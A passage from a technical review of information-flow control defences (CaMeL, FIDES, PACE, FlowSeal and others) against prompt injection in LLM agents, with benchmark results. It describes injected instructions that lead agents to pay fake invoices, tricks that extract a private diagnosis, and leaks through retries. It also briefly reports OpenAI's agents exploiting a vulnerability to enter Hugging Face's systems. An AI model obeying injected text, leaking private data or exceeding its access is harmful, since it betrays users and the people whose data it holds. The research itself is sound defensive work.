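Gregory and colleagues simulated how sensitive labels spread among agents sharing a task. An agent that handled sensitive data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task and passed it on with its messages. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the share of calls made under a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when five agents communicated through a central coordinator than when they had ideal direct links. Using more agents reduced the spread, but the number of connections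 to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement eliminated it, but the simulation used no real models and applied the strictest rules, with no declassification.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. In a test on one agent, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels but had misses in 3.9% of episodes. That may be an acceptable trade-off for an assistant that drafts replies, but for one that makes payments, it gives up the certainty that was the main reason to prefer IFC to a classifier.

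APPA instead sends a temporary copy of the agent to read the untrusted data. The copy takes on the data's restrictive label, returns an answer from a fixed list, and disappears, leaving the main agent's history unchanged. As with the yes-or-no answer in FIDES, an attacker can still make the copy choose the wrong item from the list.

None of these methods helps much when the task itself is to follow untrusted instructions, such as completing whatever is on a shared to-do list. How often this happens depends on the work. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark and found that 5% of the office tasks but 44% of the banking tasks required the planner to know what its tools had returned. IFC could therefore be much more burdensome for a banking assistant than for an office assistant, even if the banking tools took no longer to label.

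### Shells, browsers and other broad tools

The office assistant is easy to protect because each tool does one thing, but some tools both read and send. Kravchenko and colleagues describe one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. If the loop checks only the history, it finds nothing confidential and allows the call. It labels the result only after the ledger has been sent. APPA avoids this by having each tool declare what it will read, then checking the label that the call would produce before running the call.

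A declaration is much less useful for a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. One command can read a file, compress it and upload it, but the loop handles only a string of text. An accurate declaration would have to cover reading any data and sending it anywhere, so a strict policy would block almost every use. Meta had the same difficulty with warehouse jobs that contained ordinary code. A developer could label the processes that the shell starts, as Flume does, but that brings back the drawbacks of operating-system IFC.

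A shell may also give an agent ways to act that the loop doesn't control. Gregory and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check on tool calls is reliable only if the agent can't act outside the loop.

Browsers are difficult because the same tool can have very different effects, as when a click opens a menu or buys a plane ticket. Kolluri and colleagues tested an agent with 12 browser tools on copies of two websites. They required a trusted decision for seven of the tools, including clicking and typing, and left the other five, such as scrolling, unrestricted. Setting these rules took little work, but they also had to separate trusted from untrusted text within each page. They treated buttons and other parts supplied by the website as trusted, and hid users' posts behind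 variables. On the open web, somebody would have to separate the text this way for every site, and a malicious site could put an attack in its own buttons.

### Many loops instead of one

Each agent has one loop, but companies build agents with many frameworks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) lists similar tools from more than a dozen frameworks. Web search alone has at least four names across eight of them. A policy written for one framework may therefore not match the same tool in another, and each framework needs its own code to carry labels.

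A shared gateway would reduce this work for the tools connected through it, but an agent's built-in shell or browser may not use the gateway. Labels can also disappear when one agent passes its work to another or saves it for later. In Girrens and Wang's example, the agent stores the malicious invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. Their system stores the label with the invoice, so the invoice is still Untrusted when the user asks for payment. A company that used a different framework on Tuesday would keep that protection only if both frameworks stored and interpreted the label the same way.

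## Tests and deployments of information-flow control in LLM agents

Researchers usually measure the drawbacks of these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, a year before CaMeL. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel service and a bank, and gives the agent tools for each.

### How AgentDojo scores a run

Each run starts with a task from the user. In an attack run, the benchmark also hides an instruction in a tool's output, such as an email. When the agent stops, ordinary program code checks its answer and the final state of the simulated accounts. The code scores separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

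A low attack success rate means little on its own, because an assistant that refuses every tool call stops the attack but also fails the task. A run can also count as both a completed task and a successful attack, as when the office assistant sends the summary the user asked for and also pays the fake invoice.

Girrens and Wang used a version with 97 tasks, which they combined with planted instructions to make 949 attack runs. These runs mostly test whether an agent obeys text it should only read. They are probably a weaker test of the other danger, in which the agent follows the right steps but uses an attacker's account number.

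### The cost in completed tasks

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the same benchmark that year and found that hiding tool results in variables let it complete a wider range of tasks securely.

Later tests suggest that how many tasks an agent completes depends heavily on how strictly the system enforces its policies. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. Costa and colleagues found that planners needed the data returned by their tools more often in banking than in other settings.

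Girrens and Wang ran SPA, the system that plans once per request, with label checks on and off, which allows a cleaner comparison. They used gpt-5.4-nano, a small model.

| Tools the planner knows about | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real ones | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| The real ones | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Ones it invents | Off | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Ones it invents | On | 6.7% | 0.0% |

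Even without label checks, having the agent plan before reading stopped all but four of the 949 attacks. Those four were all on one banking task. Label checks stopped them too, but with the checks on, the agent completed only a little more than half as many tasks as it did without them.

About 81% of runs reached plan execution without the checks, compared with about 37% with them. The checker rejected about 53% of runs, usually because a plan passed data from an untrusted tool to a tool that required trusted input. SPA rejects the whole plan if a single argument fails the check. Many of the rejected plans were legitimate, since useful work often involves acting on outside information.

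The last two rows of the table show the drawback of a further precaution. A malicious tool could carry a description written to mislead the planner, so SPA can hide tool descriptions from it. The planner then invents the tools it needs, and software tries to match them to real ones. The matching failed in about three-quarters of runs.

Girrens and Wang also split the 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, so that later requests depended on stored results. Label checks reduced the task completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%, while the attack success rate went from 0.3% to 0.2%. AgentDojo counted two of the remaining attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

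In another test without label checks, they let the planner read the stored values directly, which should make delayed attacks easier. The attack success rate rose only to 0.6%. They attribute the small rise to the benchmark testing delayed attacks poorly, so the result isn't good evidence that this setup is safe.

### Tracking flows or checking what the user asked for

Labels show that untrusted data could affect a tool call, but not whether the user wanted the call. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) combines both kinds of information. Before each tool call, it checks for a possible path from untrusted or protected data to a harmful effect. It also compares the call with permissions that software has derived from the user's request, such as which resource a tool may act on and within what budget. Only the request can grant these permissions, so text in an email can't extend them.

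Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defences, including CaMeL and DataSentinel, which tries to detect injected instructions. Each cell below gives the success rate of the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks, followed by the share of tasks completed.

| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100.0% / 73.8% |
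| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| DataSentinel | 35.3% / 73.8% | 78.1% / 85.0% | 84.1% / 83.0% |
| PACE | 0.0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

PACE's figures are much better than SPA's, with a loss of at most three percentage points in completed tasks across all eight benchmarks in the study. But PACE's designers ran the comparison, including the versions of CaMeL and FIDES, and some results for rival systems look odd. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attacks succeeded about twice as often against FIDES as against an undefended agent running Qwen, and FIDES completed no tasks. FIDES may not have been set up well for this test, so I would put little weight on that result.

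The more informative test switched PACE's parts on and off, using Qwen and the same 1,167 cases drawn from the benchmarks. The table covers AgentDojo and AgentDyn, another agent benchmark. The full version also includes a third part, which can adjust a call or restore one that the flow check blocked.

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo: attacks / tasks | AgentDyn: attacks / tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% / 76.8% | 25.0% / 66.7% |
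| Flow check only | 0.0% / 13.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Permission check only | 0.0% / 64.6% | 1.7% / 36.7% |
| All | 0.0% / 67.2% | 0.0% / 33.3% |

The flow check stopped the attacks on both benchmarks, but it also stopped most of the useful work. In the AgentDyn cases, it proposed intervening in 5,842 of 6,647 calls (88%), another example of label creep. The permission check distinguishes a payment the user requested from one that an email requested, and it was mainly responsible for keeping the agent both safe and useful.

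This also limits how far PACE's proofs apply to its test results. Li and colleagues prove their strongest guarantee for a version that keeps every block the flow check requires, but they tested a version that can lift a block when the permission check approves the call. Lifting the block gives up the separation between untrusted data and the effect. They don't report how many tasks the stricter version completes, but the flow-only row suggests it would complete far fewer than the tested version.

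PACE was also tested with a search for new attacks aimed at it. The search covered 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker wanted something outside the user's request, with up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

### Leaks that need no injection

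An agent can also leak private data to someone who asks for it cleverly. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that holds one person's private records and answers requests from others. They devised three tricks, none of which needs an injected instruction.

In one scenario, an assistant knows Mark's mental health diagnosis and his ex-wife Emily wants it. She can share a document and invite the assistant to fill in its section, which makes disclosure look like teamwork. She can ask by email for a one-word reply while a shared page tells the assistant to write the details there. Or she can list several possible diagnoses, true and false, and ask the assistant to delete the wrong ones. The last case is an implicit flow, because the assistant writes nothing secret but reveals the diagnosis through its choice of which entries to delete.

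Their defence, FlowSeal, tracks which protected records the assistant has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the recipient isn't already authorised, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This second model doesn't receive the requester's messages, so Emily can't prompt it directly.

Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the assistant. They compared FlowSeal with prompts containing privacy instructions, including a strict prompt that requires the assistant to verify identities and get consent. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked.

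| Trick | Strict consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting wrong entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The harmless tasks didn't require the assistant to share anything sensitive. It completed 72.4% of them with FlowSeal, compared with 44.7% under the strict prompt and 75.9% under the most permissive consent prompt. In a separate test, the owner of the data agreed to every request for consent, so sharing was the right outcome. With FlowSeal, the assistant shared the data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with at least 61% with the other defences in that test. FlowSeal made it less likely to ask for permission in the first place.

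Most of FlowSeal's usefulness depends on the second model. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that blocked every write to an unknown recipient, the assistant completed no harmless tasks. When they let every such write through, it completed 79.4% of them, but 24.9% of sensitive items leaked in the shared-document attack. The labels determine when a declassification decision is needed, and the second model makes that decision. FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem explicitly excludes that model's mistakes.

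A smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts gave a similar result. The deletion trick leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items past an existing privacy checker and none past FlowSeal.

Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, but they argue that it would be vulnerable to these tricks because it leaves enforcement to the language model. In Costa and colleagues' design, however, the loop compares the labels, not the language model. The deletion trick might still work against FIDES, because it doesn't track what an agent reveals by its choice of actions.

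### Influence that passes through the model

Most of these systems assume that anything a model has read may have influenced its next action. *Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint, which tries to identify which of that material actually influenced the action. NeuroTaint examines the record of a run afterwards, so it can't block a leak.

NeuroTaint first looks for traces of the source in the arguments of a later tool call, from exact copies to passages with similar meaning. If it finds none, it tests whether the source influenced the decision to make the call. Suppose a search result contains an instruction to send all findings to a certain address, and the agent does so without repeating any of the result's words. NeuroTaint has another model predict, without rerunning the agent, whether the agent would have made the same call if the search had returned nothing relevant. If the prediction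 is no, NeuroTaint reports a flow.

The test set contained 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, half with a real flow and half without. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. A version of FIDES, which treated any path from a source to a sink as a flow, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

That comparison exaggerates NeuroTaint's advantage. Its designers built the test set around the kinds of flow it was meant to find, whereas FIDES was designed to block unsafe calls. FIDES also reported nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the 92 flows it missed. This looks more like a failure to recognise those frameworks' tools than a problem with its labels. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that measures only whether the agent did something unsafe, the two systems performed almost equally.

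NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows when the agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, but 54.7% when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a stronger model sometimes refuses the dangerous call and the test still counts it as a miss if NeuroTaint reports no flow. An auditing tool that misses some flows can still help a company investigate an incident, but it can't guarantee that no leak occurred.

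### Where the guarantees stop

Designers of IFC for agents often present proofs as its advantage over classifiers. Garby and colleagues object that a guarantee covers only the parts of a system where information is tracked, and that tracking rarely covers the whole system. Besides the skipped branch that CaMeL's interpreter overlooks, they found a leak outside the interpreter. If CaMeL's policy blocks a plan, ordinary, unlabeled code can start another attempt. Whether the first attempt was blocked may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. One bit rarely matters, but the surrounding code allows repeated attempts, and an attacker who can steer them can extract the whole secret.

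They also criticise exceptions, such as FIDES's option to let a yes-or-no answer through a policy, that a reviewer looking at a particular run can't easily tell apart from leaks caused by an attack. Costa and colleagues didn't use that option in their evaluation.

The designers have given partial answers. Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves named formal proof as a crucial direction for further work on CaMeL, and Costa and colleagues defended the limits of FIDES by arguing that full noninterference would be too restrictive.

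Garby and colleagues present LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every exception to the flow rules must be written in the code. They proved a form of noninterference for the whole language and checked the proof by computer. The proof covers the same interpreter that calls the model, so it applies to the running program as well as to the mathematical definition of the language. In AgentDojo's banking setting, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

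Noninterference still rejects agents that are supposed to reveal some information. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proposes a less strict definition, also checked by computer. It compares the agent with a hypothetical copy that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys injected instructions. The agent is secure if the copy could also be made to leak everything the agent leaks.

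For example, suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker's email says "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, the attacker learns nothing that a meeting request wouldn't have revealed, so this is not a leak under the definition. If the email also asks for a password reset code held in the assistant's memory and the assistant sends it, that is a leak, because the twin would never send the code. Nobody has to list the permitted releases separately, because the plan already determines them.

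Dongol proves that one simple defence always works within his formal model. Before the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that secrets don't affect when the language model obeys. Withdrawing the tools after the agent has read the text isn't enough, because the agent can act on the injection first.

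This defence would prevent the office assistant from emailing a summary of its inbox. The assistant would still satisfy the definition, because its twin loses the same tool. A system that refused every call would also satisfy it, so Dongol says task completion needs a separate check. His model excludes agents that, like FIDES, choose each call as they go. It also excludes attacks that cause harm without leaking anything, such as getting an agent to pay a fake invoice.

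### Delays, approvals and policies

A company would need more than AgentDojo scores to decide whether to use one of these systems, but the published results on the systems' other drawbacks are incomplete.

| System | Added time, money or tokens | Approvals by users | Who set the rules in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | Not in the main results | None; a rejected plan ends the request | The researchers, for each AgentDojo setting |
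| PACE | Not in the main results | Not in the main results | Software, from each request, plus the researchers' rules for each benchmark |
| FlowSeal | 18% more money per run and 10 more model calls | 0.71 consent requests per run when the owner always agreed | The benchmarks, which marked the sensitive records |
| NeuroTaint | 0.25 seconds per step and 457 tokens per question about influence, after the run | None during the run | The researchers, who listed the sources and sinks |

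FlowSeal's extra calls come mainly from the assistant rewriting blocked messages and retrying. Shim and colleagues report that the time per run rose from 5.4 to 7.5 seconds. But a run without FlowSeal includes about 47 model calls, which could hardly finish in 5.4 seconds, so these may be times per call. If so, the total time rose by more than the 37% they report, because the number of calls also rose.

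The missing approval figures matter more, because SPA could probably recover many of its lost tasks by asking the user to approve untrusted values. Girrens and Wang suggest allowing limited endorsement, but without a test, we can't tell how many approval requests a user would get in an ordinary working day.

Counting approvals also isn't enough to judge an approval system. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, which permits the assistant to send one message. An injected instruction makes the assistant use that permission to send Alice's private data, and the system then blocks the reply she wanted. Approving the exact text prevents this leak, but an attacker who can see when the reply arrives can still learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

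None of these tests shows how hard it would be for a company to write its own rules. The researchers knew the benchmarks' tools in advance, and the benchmarks don't include colleagues who disagree about who may see a file. Li and colleagues set their rules before the final runs, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much work the rules took.

### Research code and products

Most of this work is still research code. Girrens and Wang released SPA as an archive for reproducing their results, and Li and colleagues supplied PACE's code with their paper. FlowSeal has worked with live Gmail and Notion accounts, but only in a small test with planted data. NeuroTaint is closer to being ready for developers to adopt, because it takes only a few lines of code to attach to agents built with the popular LangChain framework and comes with a default list of sources and sinks. However, it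 only audits agents and doesn't enforce anything.

FIDES has the most obvious commercial connection, since Costa and colleagues built it at Microsoft. Shim and colleagues describe the available version as a notebook, a document of runnable code, built on Microsoft's Agent Framework. They left it out of their tests partly because they couldn't connect it to their benchmarks. The notebook is still some way from being a protection that the product turns on for its customers.

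Much of the evidence is also very new. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, lists CaMeL as peer reviewed but FIDES and NeuroTaint as not yet reviewed. It therefore advises readers to discount conclusions about run-time enforcement and information-flow auditing more heavily.

Model providers can offer lighter defences that require much less work from their customers. Some offer filters for incoming text. Shim and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. A customer gets that improvement by changing models, without labelling anything. The figure is the vendor's own, however, and prompt injection remains a problem. In tests by Li and colleagues, the most effective attacks succeeded every time against an undefended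 agent running gpt-5.6-luna.

The evaluations of these systems include no usage figures or accounts of customers asking for labels, so they can't establish demand. They do suggest why a buyer might choose a weaker defence. With the DataSentinel detector, an agent running gpt-5.6-luna completed 83% of AgentDojo's tasks, more than with any other defence in the table and more than with none. The detector also let the strongest attacks through 84% of the time, but a customer who tested it only on ordinary work wouldn't discover that.
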